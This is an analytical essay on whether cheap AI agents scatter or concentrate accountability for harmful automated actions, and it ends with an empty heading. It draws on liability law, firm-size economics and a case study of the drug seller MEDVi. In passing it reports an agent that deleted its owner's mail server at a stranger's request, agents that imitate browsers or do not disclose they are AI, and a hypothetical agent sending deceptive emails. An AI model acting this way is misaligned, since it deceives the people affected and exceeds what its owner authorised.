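# Whether cheap AI agents scatter or concentrate accountability for harmful automated actions

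## What accountability for an automated action consists of

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or changing files, with little human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to answer customers, process refunds and run advertising, and one or two people can now use them for work that once took a department. When such an operation breaks the law or hurts someone, the victim, a court or a regulator needs someone to hold responsible. Cheap agents could make that harder, because they give many small operators the power to do harm, and those operators are hard to find and have little money. They could also make it easier, because most of those operators depend on the same few suppliers.

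Definitions of an agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and set four tests for inclusion. An agent had to do most of a task without supervision. It had to pursue a goal stated only in general terms, which in practice meant making at least three calls to other programs on its own. It had to change things outside the conversation, and it had to cope with vague instructions across different kinds of task. A chatbot that drafts an email for a person to send fails the third test, but it would pass that test if it had the address list and could send the email itself.

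### The chain behind one email

Suppose the owners of a two-person company that sells garden furniture online tell an agent to win back old customers. The agent sends 10,000 emails headed "Problem with your order" to people in the customer file. Nobody's order has a problem, and some recipients had asked months earlier for no more advertising.

The marketing agent behind those emails runs on a model from a model provider, a company that trains an AI model and supplies it to others (statutes and bills usually say "developer"). An agent maker built the agent and sells it to customers. The furniture company is the deployer, the firm or person that uses an agent for its own purposes. The recipients are the affected people. One company can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does by training the model inside ChatGPT Agent and selling the agent. Most agent makers rent the model, though, and Staufer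 and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The EU's AI Act draws similar lines between providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers.

Nobody in this chain sees all of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that in AI supply chains generally, users know best what they want the system for but may not know about weaknesses that companies earlier in the chain have already identified. Model providers, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once somebody has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting. The furniture company's provider, for example, does not know who opted out of what.

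The law nonetheless holds the furniture company responsible. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the CAN-SPAM Act, which bans deceptive subject lines and gives a business ten working days to honour an opt-out. Each email that breaks the rules can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. A company that hires another firm to do its email marketing cannot contract away its own duty, and the two may both be liable. In Britain, according to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), businesses are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even if someone else designed or supplied it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. So at least one party is liable on paper, though people may not be able to find that party or get anything from it.

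### Five parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition assumes that the forum knows who the actor is, which is in doubt when agents are involved. A definition by Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, starts a step earlier, with establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility. "Consequences" also covers outcomes that don't always occur together. For example, a fine paid to the state does not compensate the victim. For harm done through agents, it helps to keep five things separate.

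1. Finding: someone connects the emails to a person or company with a name and an address.
2. Explanation: the responsible party gives an account of what happened, with records that others can check.
3. Stopping: the emails cease.
4. Sanction: a fine, a ban or a prison sentence falls on someone.
5. Compensation: the people harmed get money.

Accountability scatters when a victim or regulator has to pursue more parties to get the same result, or when a smaller share of those parties can be found and can pay. It concentrates when practical or legal responsibility shifts to a few parties on whom many others depend. The five parts do not have to change together. Suppose the company that delivers the emails closes the furniture seller's account within an hour, without learning who owns the business or where that subject line came from. Stopping has concentrated in the delivery company, but the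 other four parts have not changed. The delivery company is a chokepoint, meaning a party that many actors must go through and that can refuse, report or expel them.

Finding who is responsible for an automated action depends on what traces the agent leaves. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents published stable identifiers that let websites recognise their traffic, while 6 explicitly imitated an ordinary browser. For 21, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. They read documentation and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation says. If a provider verified every customer's identity and kept logs, the information needed to find who was responsible would instead be concentrated in its records.

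The evidence needed to explain an action can be scattered even when the right defendant is in court, because the owners have the customer file, the agent maker has the log of actions and the provider has the model. This problem gets worse as agents hand work to other agents. Interviewed in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a task split among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

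A company's small size can help the regulator impose sanctions, because a prosecutor who wants to punish an individual at a two-person company has only two people to consider. Small size hurts compensation most, since compensation requires somebody with money. The FTC can seek redress for consumers that includes the value of their lost time, but a company with no money can't pay it.

### Why regulators have leaned on large firms

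Large firms are few, visible and usually able to pay. They are also vicariously liable for their staff, which means an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in its service, even if the employer was not careless. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, sets out the economic case. An employee who could never pay the damages has too little reason to take care, and an employer who owes nothing has little reason to insist on it. An employer who owes the full amount will supervise its employees, often better than a court would. An outsider may also find it very expensive to work out which of a firm's many employees did the damage, while the firm can investigate itself.

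The arrangement has flaws. Kraakman reports Jennifer Arlen's argument that a firm that monitors its staff also produces evidence against itself, and so may choose to monitor less. He also cites Steven Shavell's warning that outside large enterprises there is no reason to presume that the party in charge is richer than the party acting for it. That warning applies to the furniture company, because its "staff" is software that owns nothing and its owners may have little themselves.

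Size also mattered because doing harm at scale used to take capital. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes how large-scale copyright infringers once needed a business model, because copying and distribution required substantial investment. After the internet arrived, friends and strangers doing each other small favours could infringe on the same scale, and few of them had a factory that authorities could raid.

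### The problem of many hands

Large organisations have what Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to assign moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson rejected two common responses, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the organisation as a whole, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and whether they acted willingly. Ignorance is only a partial excuse on this view. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, holds that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's particular act without having foreseen it, if that type of fault is common enough that a competent official would expect it. The furniture sellers could not have predicted that subject line, but anyone who uses agents knows that they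 sometimes write false things.

Several writers have applied the idea to AI. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the inputs that may combine in one action: the agent maker's standing instructions, the user's request, the text the model generates, the tools, other agents and the surrounding environment. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request and without the owner's knowledge. Those who might be blamed include the owner, the person who made the request, and the provider whose training left the model open to this kind of pressure.

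Inside a two-person furniture company, the problem of working out who is responsible nearly disappears, because there are only two people. It reappears along the company's chain of suppliers, which is worse for a victim. Vicarious liability lets a victim sue an employer without identifying which employee caused the harm, but the furniture company does not employ anyone at the agent maker or the model provider, and neither of them employs the furniture company.

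Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance, whose job is to watch for defects in the organisation and whom others can blame if they fail. He concedes the irony of "creating more hands" to solve a problem caused by having too many. Across a chain of separate companies, some outside authority would have to name the overseers.

### Gatekeepers

One established form of accountability is gatekeeper liability, which Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. His standard cases were lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain distinguishes three roles in Kraakman's scheme. A whistleblower alerts the authorities, a bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone monitors a client over a long relationship.

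Kraakman set four conditions for compelling anyone to do this, and a model provider meets them unevenly.

The misconduct must be serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer can be enough to deter it. That is plausible for sellers who cannot be found or cannot pay, but less so for a company with a shopfront and a reputation. Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper must also be missing or too weak. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) observes that gatekeepers usually do not profit from the misconduct they could prevent. But a provider that charges by the amount of text processed profits slightly from every unlawful email, though it may lose more from the embarrassment.

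Third, the gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. This condition looks the hardest to satisfy. In Staufer and colleagues' sample, 9 of the 30 agents let the customer choose among models from different providers. A determined spammer can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the provider's servers. Finally, the gatekeeper must be able to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. The provider's servers process the subject line, so software could flag it as suspicious, but telling that it is false requires knowing about the orders. The provider may also never see the opt-outs, which are in the furniture company's spreadsheet.

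Even where all four conditions hold, Kraakman counted the costs to innocent customers. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) is more sceptical. It argues that such liability is justified only where adding it to the liability of individuals and firms deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives, which is very hard to show. The case for gatekeeper liability is somewhat stronger when deployers are small, because direct liability is weaker against them. Regulators short of staff find the approach attractive anyway. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes rules that require firms to write inspection rights into their contracts with third parties, and to pressure or punish those that break the law. He warns that badly designed rules create a large area of unaccountable private authority.

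### One firm of 1,000 people, or 500 firms of two

To see how the counts change, suppose 500 two-person firms replace a marketing firm of 1,000 people and do the same total amount of work. (Whether agents shrink firms like this is an empirical question.) The old firm and the new ones all run their agents on one provider's model. The old firm had $25 million in assets and each new firm has $50,000, so total assets are also unchanged. The regulator can carry out 20 inspections a year.

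| | One firm of 1,000 | 500 firms of two |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers to pursue if all of them break the rule | 1 | 500 |
| Inspections needed to see every deployer once | 1 | 500 |
| Time that takes | Weeks | 25 years |
| Model providers | 1 | 1 |
| Most that victims can collect from the deployer after one campaign does $1 million of damage | $1 million | $50,000 |

The inspection figure overstates the work, since a two-person firm takes less time to inspect. But even if each visit took a tenth as long as a visit to the old firm, total inspection time would still be 50 times what it was. In the last row, victims recover five cents on the dollar, even if no one has become poorer. Victims of any of the old firm's campaigns could claim against its whole balance sheet, whereas now they can claim against only one of 500.

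How much the single provider helps the regulator depends on where the fault lies. If the model tends to write deceptive subject lines when asked to win back customers, one examination of the model could uncover the cause of 500 firms' violations, and one fix could end them. Staufer and colleagues note this advantage of a concentrated market, but also note that a single safety lapse spreads to everyone. If instead the owners are loading customer lists without removing the people who opted out, the provider's model is working properly, and the regulator has to inspect all 500 firms.

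Assuming one provider is generous, though perhaps not very, given how few model families Staufer and colleagues found. Their sample leans towards concentration because it included only agents that were popular or had a large or prominent maker, so it would miss small operators using obscure tools.

### Two hypotheses

The scattering hypothesis is that as agents spread, victims and regulators must pursue more parties for the same result, or a smaller share of those parties can be found and can pay. If it is right, more complaints should concern businesses with few staff, more investigations should end without identifying the operator, and the gap between damages awarded and damages paid should widen. The hypothesis would be less plausible if firms did not get smaller, if large deployers still caused most of the harm, or if small firms paid about as often as large ones, for instance because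 they carried insurance.

The concentration hypothesis is that a few model providers, platforms and payment firms come to carry more of the responsibility, in law or in practice. Market share is not enough to establish this, because three companies could supply every agent in the world and be held responsible for none of their actions. Better evidence would be court judgments against providers, statutes that give them duties, or account closures that are followed by a fall in harm. The hypothesis is weaker if expelled operators return within days using another model, if providers cannot tell lawful use from unlawful, or if their contracts shift the cost to customers and courts uphold those contracts.

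Cheap AI agents could concentrate one part of accountability and scatter another. The ability to stop harmful actions might concentrate in a few providers, while responsibility for compensation scatters among thousands of firms that cannot pay. Agents might also do neither, if most of them end up inside the large companies that regulators already watch. So we need to identify which part of accountability a piece of evidence concerns before counting it for either side. If a provider closed 10,000 accounts and the spam stopped, that would be good evidence that the ability to stop harmful actions had concentrated, but it would not show whether any recipient was compensated.

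## Whether cheap agents make firms smaller

Agents scatter responsibility among many small companies only if many small companies end up doing the work, and they may not, because large companies can buy the same agents. Economists' standard account of company size shows what agents would have to change for companies to become smaller.

### Make or buy

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) asks why companies exist if people can buy any service they need from each other. Economists at the time usually described prices as directing production, but inside a company, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it. Coase argued that companies exist because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for each purchase. Some needs are also hard to describe in advance. An employment contract helps because it sets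 only the limits within which the employee will follow instructions, so the employer can fill in the details later.

A company therefore does a task itself when organising the work internally costs less than buying it on the market. In Coase's terms, a firm grows when it takes in a transaction it could have left to the market and shrinks when it gives one up, whatever its headcount. If the two furniture sellers drop their marketing agency and have an AI agent write the emails under their direction, their firm has grown in this sense without hiring anybody.

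Taxes and rules also affect firm size. Coase noted that a sales tax makes firms larger because it falls on purchases between firms but not on the same work done within one. Laws that exempt small firms have the opposite effect.

Oliver Williamson worked out when buying from outside becomes dangerous. Nobody can foresee everything, so any complicated contract has gaps. When circumstances change and a lot of money is at stake, a supplier may exploit those gaps, which economists call opportunism. Williamson (2009) argues in *Transaction Cost Economics* that simple market contracts usually work well for generic assets, because either side can go elsewhere. As assets become specific to one relationship, doing the work in-house becomes more advantageous. Suppose an outside developer builds the furniture sellers a warehouse system that only the developer understands. If the delivery company changes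 its label format the week before Christmas, the developer can charge almost any price to update the system.

Williamson also warned that people can always find some transaction cost to explain an outcome after the fact. A large or falling cost helps explain why work is done within a firm or through the market only if that cost differs between the two. The warning applies to much of the discussion about agents, because agents lower the cost of both using the market and running a firm.

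Suppose answering customers' questions takes $2,000 of labour a month, whoever does it. If the furniture sellers hire someone, recruiting, instructing and checking that person takes another $900 of their time. If they use an outside service, comparing offers, negotiating and checking the work takes $1,200, so they hire. What they do after agents arrive depends on how much each of these extra costs falls.

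| | Extra cost of hiring | Extra cost of buying | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $900 | $1,200 | Hire |
| Agents halve both costs | $450 | $600 | Hire |
| Agents cut hiring costs by 30%, buying costs by 60% | $630 | $480 | Buy |
| Agents cut hiring costs by 60%, buying costs by 30% | $360 | $840 | Hire |

The theory gives no reason to expect any one of the last three rows over the others. The table also omits an outcome in which an agent answers the customers and most of the $2,000 disappears. The firm then has one fewer employee, even though its owners moved no work to another company.

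### Predictions in both directions

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from the costs of using markets: learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring whether the other side complies. Agents could do these tasks at very low cost. An agent can ask for dozens of quotes at once and keep negotiating for months without taking up anyone's time. The paper predicts significant shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but it does not predict that firms will shrink.

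It also describes new problems that agents would create. One is congestion. When a tailored job application takes almost no effort, employers get too many and have trouble finding the right candidate. Sellers facing agents that compare every price may make their prices harder to compare. One person can also use agents to run many fake identities, so a spammer banned from a platform may return under another account. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with posting fees and stronger identity checks, and they think agents could make verification cheaper. Until that happens, these problems mainly affect people dealing with strangers, which is a reason to keep work inside the firm.

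Companies may also keep work in-house because someone has to answer for the result. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) accepts that agents make markets cheaper to use, but argues that the usual comparison of costs overlooks this need. A company may have to defend a piece of AI-assisted work as its own action, and it is unclear who can do that when several companies contributed to the work. A bank that must explain a refused loan to a regulator might reasonably pay more to handle the whole process itself.

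Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that agents could make firms larger, because the limits on companies' growth look like human limitations. People can tell each other only so much, and most of them dislike work, so a big organisation spends heavily on meetings and supervision. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers could in principle build them not to shirk. A firm with many agents could also use the data from their work to improve every copy. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which the cost of keeping unrelated skills in one firm falls until the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate across many industries. They offer this as a possibility for economists to study, without data to show that it is happening. If it did happen, regulators would have fewer companies to find.

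There was a similar argument about information technology. *The Headless Firm* (2026) cites earlier research that documented a move towards decentralised firms. It also cites a model in which cheaper communication makes organisations flatter, though a flatter organisation can still be very large.

### New companies since ChatGPT

*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of new firms, covers 12.8 million company registrations in China from 2021 to 2024. It groups them into hexagons of about five square kilometres and counts a hexagon as strong in AI skills if someone there filed at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019. About 6% of hexagons qualified. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of new firms per quarter rose by roughly five more in each AI-strong hexagon than in other hexagons in the same city. Across the country, that comes to about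 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new registrations.

Small firms account for the entire increase, and the number of new large firms fell. Founding teams shrank, first-time founders made up a larger share, and growth was strongest in sectors such as retail, online platforms and business services. When Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with patents unrelated to AI, the effect largely vanished, so the result probably doesn't just reflect areas with more business activity.

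The 6.0% figure is less certain than the local comparison behind it. It would be too high if some founders just registered a few kilometres from where they would have registered anyway, and too low if AI also helped founders in the comparison areas. "Small" here means registered capital below one million yuan, about $140,000, which does not directly measure staff. New Chinese companies of both sizes already had only about two executives on average. Since July 2024, Chinese company law has also required owners to pay in their registered capital within five years, which gives them a good reason to register less. That change would not easily explain a gap between neighbouring hexagons, but it may explain some of the national rise in small firms' share of registrations, from 34% before ChatGPT to 51% after.

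American data show smaller changes in the same direction. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares markets, each an industry in one state, by how much of their work generative AI could do. In the more exposed markets, the number of startups formed rose by 6% after ChatGPT's release, while the average startup became 4% smaller. Total employment hardly changed. Of the available evidence, this comes closest to many small firms replacing one large one, but a 6% increase in startups formed is far smaller than the 500-fold increase in firms in the earlier example.

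### People who start alone

Product Hunt is a website where people launch software products and other users vote on them. It records how many makers each product has, which official registers often don't. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) analysed 160,143 launches between April 2020 and July 2025. Launches rose by 40% from 2022 to 2023. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches. The shift was largest in categories where teams had been the norm, such as financial technology.

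Teams still did better, and their share of each day's ten highest-ranked products rose from 50% to 53% after ChatGPT, with the gains going mainly to teams of more than three. Their share of all products fell by only two percentage points, which seems small beside a 90% gap in growth. Part of the difference may be timing, because the two-point figure is an average over the whole period since ChatGPT, while the 90% figure compares 2025 with 2022.

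Most of these products are hardly businesses. Before ChatGPT, 95.1% of solo launches had no update on the site within a year, and afterwards 97% had none. Kim and colleagues read this as people trying out ideas cheaply. Some makers had not yet formed a company, and others never would. The 160,000 launches are therefore not 160,000 firms, although a product without a company behind it can still harm its users.

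*Solo Founders Report 2025* (Walker and Shad, 2025) uses data on incorporated startups from Carta, a company that keeps startups' ownership records. The share of new US startups with a single founder rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025, a rise that began before ChatGPT was released. Solo founders still hire, typically making their first hire 399 days after incorporation, compared with 480 days for companies with several founders. They started 30% of the companies founded in 2024 but received 14.7% of the cash raised that year in priced rounds, where investors buy shares at an agreed price.

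### Doing the same work with fewer people

Existing companies could also shrink. Gupta and colleagues followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, which had 11 employees on average. A startup with all its tasks exposed to generative AI would have cut its staff by 8%, and the cuts began within two quarters of ChatGPT's release. But only 31% of the average startup's tasks were exposed. If the effect is proportional, the average startup lost about 2.5% of its staff, or roughly a quarter of one job. More exposed startups were also more likely to reach the top quarter for sales and to raise venture capital, so some of them may grow later.

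The gap looks larger among companies built around AI from the start. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) examined startups backed by Y Combinator, an investor in very young companies, along with other venture-backed firms. It found that AI-native startups were 25% smaller than others of the same industry and cohort, with fewer managers and comparable valuations. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, citing the full paper, reports a 12% gap in the wider sample. It also reports raw averages of about 13 workers against 42 among Y Combinator companies, but most of that difference disappeared after adjusting for industry and cohort. The findings are correlations, and founders who want a small company may prefer to build AI products.

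Firms that built AI into their product, so that the software delivers a service people used to provide, had about ten fewer employees than comparable firms. Giving staff AI tools did not predict a smaller headcount. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses a much broader survey of American businesses, found something similar. Using AI to augment tasks was common (66%), while reducing employment because of it was rare (2%). Falls in employment were associated with investment in AI and its use across business functions, and once the analysis accounted for those, individual workers' use of AI made no difference. Agents carry out work rather than help someone else do it, so they look more like the kind of AI associated with smaller staffs, but this is an inference because neither study isolates agents.

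### Cheap money and firms that grow

Neville, Dowd and Steinfeld (2026) report in *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025* that the average company at Series D, a late round of venture funding, had 131 employees in 2025, 29% below the 2023 peak. At Series B, the average fell from 53 to 45. The median company at the seed stage, the earliest, has four. They attribute much of the decline to AI and point out that hiring slowed around the time ChatGPT appeared.

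Their own figures suggest another explanation, that startups hired too many people during a boom and would have cut back afterwards with or without AI. Investors had record sums to spend in 2021 and 2022, and startups used the money to hire. Hiring peaked in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, and by January 2026 it was 65% lower. The study by Gupta and colleagues is less open to this objection, because it compares startups that went through the same funding slump but differed in how much of their work AI could do. It finds a much smaller effect than the Carta averages would suggest.

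There is also evidence that AI makes firms bigger. Cai and colleagues cite Tania Babina and colleagues (2024), who found that American firms investing in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mostly because they developed new products. That study covers the years before ChatGPT, when using AI generally meant hiring specialists and owning a lot of data, so its findings may have little bearing on a tool that anyone can rent by the month. It does show that a company that saves labour on one task can use the savings to do more.

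Small firms have also tended to adopt new technology late, as several studies listed by Gupta and colleagues found. The usual reasons are a lack of capital and too little scale to spread the cost. Pay-per-use pricing removes much of that barrier. But if large companies still make better use of agents, they could grow faster than new firms even as the number of new firms rises.

### What the data miss about agents

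Nearly all of this evidence concerns AI that wrote text or code on request. The Chinese registrations end in December 2024, a month before OpenAI released Operator, its first agent. The Product Hunt data run to July 2025, so they include a few months when agents were available. Software that can run a refund desk probably affects staffing at least as much as software that can draft a refund policy, but none of these studies measured this.

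Most of these studies also look at how companies begin. A founder can get a website, a logo and a business plan from a chatbot in an afternoon. Agents would matter most in the ongoing work of running the company, such as handling complaints, suppliers and tax returns. No study here follows new firms for long enough to see whether they stay small, or whether the successful ones hire as successful startups have in the past.

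The data also do not show whether established firms are handing more of their work to outsiders, which was Coase's question, or what share of emails, sales or payments passes through small companies. If the number of small sellers doubled while the ten largest still sent 90% of the advertising, victims and regulators would still deal mostly with the same ten companies.

### How many parties an overseer would face

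The regulator in the earlier example needed 25 years to inspect all 500 firms. If the number of firms rose by the 6% that Gupta and colleagues found, it would need 26 and a half years. On that evidence, AI has so far slightly worsened a problem that regulators of small businesses already had. The Chinese figures are more daunting in absolute terms. An extra 51,000 firms a quarter is about 200,000 a year, and inspecting one in a hundred of them would take 2,000 more visits annually.

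How quickly firms come and go could matter as much as how many there are. A regulator can plan inspections around companies that will still exist next year, but not around products that one person launches and abandons. By the time a complaint arrives, the maker may be working on something else under another name.

The number of parties behind a single incident could also rise, even if the number of sellers stayed the same. Suppose the furniture sellers hire three specialist companies to handle their email marketing, refunds and advertising, because agents have made such companies easy to find and manage. A complaint about a misleading email followed by a refused refund may then involve three companies' records instead of one. But if all 500 sellers use the same three specialists, those companies are good places for the regulator to start.

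Company counts can also make control look more scattered than it is. If one person runs 50 online shops through 50 registered companies, each with an agent answering the mail, the register shows 50 small firms. An overseer who connects the companies can deal with that one person, but otherwise may close the same business 50 times.

Headcount is an even weaker guide to how much harm a company can do. MEDVi, a two-person company with the sales of a large firm, would barely affect any of these statistics, and a regulator that prioritized companies by headcount would look at it last.

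## MEDVi, a two-person company selling at large-firm scale

MEDVi is an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, started it from his house with $20,000, and his brother Elliot is the only other full-time employee. According to Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales*, the company had sales of $401 million in 2025 and was on track for $1.8 billion in 2026. The New York Times, which profiled MEDVi in April 2026, said it had verified the company's revenue and profits from financial records. Buntz (2026) reports in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* that some readers doubted the numbers, one because the website's traffic looked too low.

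### What AI did and what MEDVi bought

Gallagher used AI to write code, make advertisements and run much of the customer service. He said his tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and the image and video generators Midjourney and Runway. MEDVi also paid contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies, so more than two people worked on it.

Two suppliers handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. CareValidate sells a ready-made telehealth platform, and OpenLoop Health provides medical services that other companies sell under their own brands. According to MEDVi's website, OpenLoop's clinicians decide whether to prescribe. A company that outsources all of this would have few employees even without AI, and nobody has published figures that separate the effect of outsourcing from that of AI. MEDVi kept mostly the advertising and the customers for itself, and most of the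 accusations against it concern advertising.

### The alleged harms

MEDVi's main products are compounded versions of semaglutide and tirzepatide, the active ingredients in the brand-name drugs Wegovy and Zepbound. Both are GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite. A compounding pharmacy mixes a drug itself, and the FDA, the US drug regulator, does not approve the result. Pharmacies may copy an approved drug during a shortage, but the FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. Many sellers then added ingredients such as vitamin B12 and called the product personalised. In April 2026 the FDA said such a mixture might still count as a copy unless the prescriber documented a significant difference for the particular patient.

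The news site Futurism reported in May 2025 that MEDVi's website showed patients who did not exist. Someone had used AI to change the faces in before-and-after photographs that had circulated online for years. Gallagher later acknowledged to the Times that the first version of the site had used such pictures. At least one doctor shown on the site told Futurism that he had nothing to do with the company.

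The advertisements had similar problems. On 3 April 2026, Buntz's publication found more than 5,000 active MEDVi ads in the public ad library of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Many ran under the names of doctors who appear to be invented, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". After Business Insider asked Gallagher about the ads, the number fell to about 2,800. He told its reporters that "maybe 30%" of MEDVi's advertising went through affiliates, marketers who earn a commission on the customers they send. If that is right, MEDVi and the agencies it hired placed most of the advertising, though the figure does not show who placed the ads with invented doctors.

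One product, a tirzepatide tablet, may not work at all. Darby Day, a customer in North Carolina, paid $279.99 for a month's supply. He alleges that he never consulted a clinician and only submitted his medical history, height and weight. His lawyers argue that digestive enzymes destroy tirzepatide before it reaches the blood. In Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1*, a spokesperson for Eli Lilly, which makes the approved injection, said there were no human studies of any tirzepatide taken by mouth. Lilly competes with the compounders, but if a published trial existed, they could easily cite it to refute the claim.

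### The FDA letter

On 20 February 2026 the FDA sent warning letters to 30 telehealth companies, including "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi". It objected to material on medvi.io suggesting that MEDVi made the drugs itself, and to claims such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®", which the agency said falsely implied FDA approval. Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding* reports that agency staff had read the companies' websites in December 2025, and that the companies had 15 days to respond or risk seizure of their products or a court order. Having only two employees did not keep MEDVi from receiving a letter, because the FDA was looking at websites.

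MEDVi replied publicly on 8 April. It said that medvi.io belonged to an affiliate marketing agency and carried outdated text, and that it had made the affiliate remove the material. It added, "My company MEDVi has never received a letter from the FDA."

There are reasons to doubt this account. The letter carries MEDVi's legal name and an email address the company uses. Harrison Dupré, in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, adds that medvi.io had no affiliate notice when Futurism first examined it, and that it directed enquiries to an address at medvi.org, which MEDVi acknowledges as its own site. In December 2025, medvi.org displayed the same MEDVi-branded bottles that the FDA objected to on medvi.io. Harrison Dupré asked MEDVi who the affiliate was and when it had taken over medvi.io, but MEDVi did not answer.

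The FDA may be able to settle part of this. It emailed another letter in the same batch, FDA's *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026), with a read receipt requested. If it did the same for MEDVi, its records may show whether anyone opened the message.

The affiliate explanation makes accountability harder even if it is false, because someone has to spend time disproving it. If it is true, the FDA has to find an agency that MEDVi has not publicly named. The letter seems to have had some effect, since archived pages suggest that the bottles were removed from medvi.org's homepage afterwards. But in April Harrison Dupré found another working page on the site that still showed MEDVi-labelled drugs, including the tablets.

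### Who pursued whom

Several regulators, customers and advocates have acted over MEDVi or the kind of advertising it used, and they have chosen different targets.

| Who acted | Target | Subject | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer, May 2025 | MEDVi | Alleged breach of federal phone-marketing law | MEDVi did not appear in court; the plaintiff dropped the case |
| National Consumers League and others, September 2025 | MEDVi and five other sellers | Request for an FTC investigation | No public outcome |
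| Darby Day, November 2025 | OpenLoop and the pharmacy Triad Rx | Alleged racketeering and fraud over the tablets | Motion to dismiss pending in February 2026 |
| 35 state attorneys general, December 2025 | Meta | AI-generated weight-loss advertising | Letter sent |
| FDA, February 2026 | MEDVi | Misleading drug claims | MEDVi denied receiving the letter |
| Email recipients, March 2026 | MEDVi | Alleged spam by affiliates | Class action filed |

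The phone case shows that a plaintiff can identify a company and still get no explanation from it. MEDVi did not answer the suit, and the plaintiff withdrew after the court noted the default, possibly because of a private settlement.

The email case deals with affiliates more effectively, because recipients can sue the company whose product an email promotes without finding the sender, however many affiliates the company uses. The complaint cites a message headed "This might be the easiest way to start Ozempic", which came from a nonsensical address and linked to a MEDVi page. *BB&K Wins Dismissal of Anti-Spam Suit*, by the law firm Best Best & Krieger, describes a federal ruling that California's anti-spam law applies to those who advertise in an email and not to those who merely send it. *Court Says California's Anti-Spam Statute Doesn't Regulate Affiliate Networks*, on Eric Goldman's blog,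 reports another court's ruling that the law does not cover the networks that connect advertisers with affiliates. The suit claims $1,000 per email for at least 100,000 people, which comes to $100 million even if each person received only one.

Day's lawyers did not name MEDVi as a defendant, although he bought the tablets there. Their complaint, *Day v. OpenLoop Health Inc* (2025), relies on a federal racketeering law that was written for organised crime but also lets private victims sue. Two facts in the complaint may explain the choice of defendants. The lawyers found no public information about MEDVi's owners or managers beyond the address of its registered agent, a business that accepts official papers for other companies, and they knew that MEDVi had ignored the phone case. OpenLoop, by contrast, has a headquarters, a chief executive who gives interviews and a large business to protect.

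OpenLoop and Triad Rx deny wrongdoing. They argue that compounding is legal, that no law requires FDA approval for compounded tablets, and that Day has not alleged an injury that the racketeering law covers. Day's law firm has since filed a second racketeering case over tirzepatide tablets, *Freeland v. Foothills Pharmacy* (2026).

Meta alone could stop thousands of the advertisements without finding out who paid for each one. Federal law protects platforms from much of the liability for what others post, so the attorneys general may have had a better chance of persuading Meta than of suing it successfully. But Meta has a financial reason to move slowly. Buntz cites a Reuters report that the company had projected a tenth of its 2024 revenue would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

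### Many storefronts and one supplier

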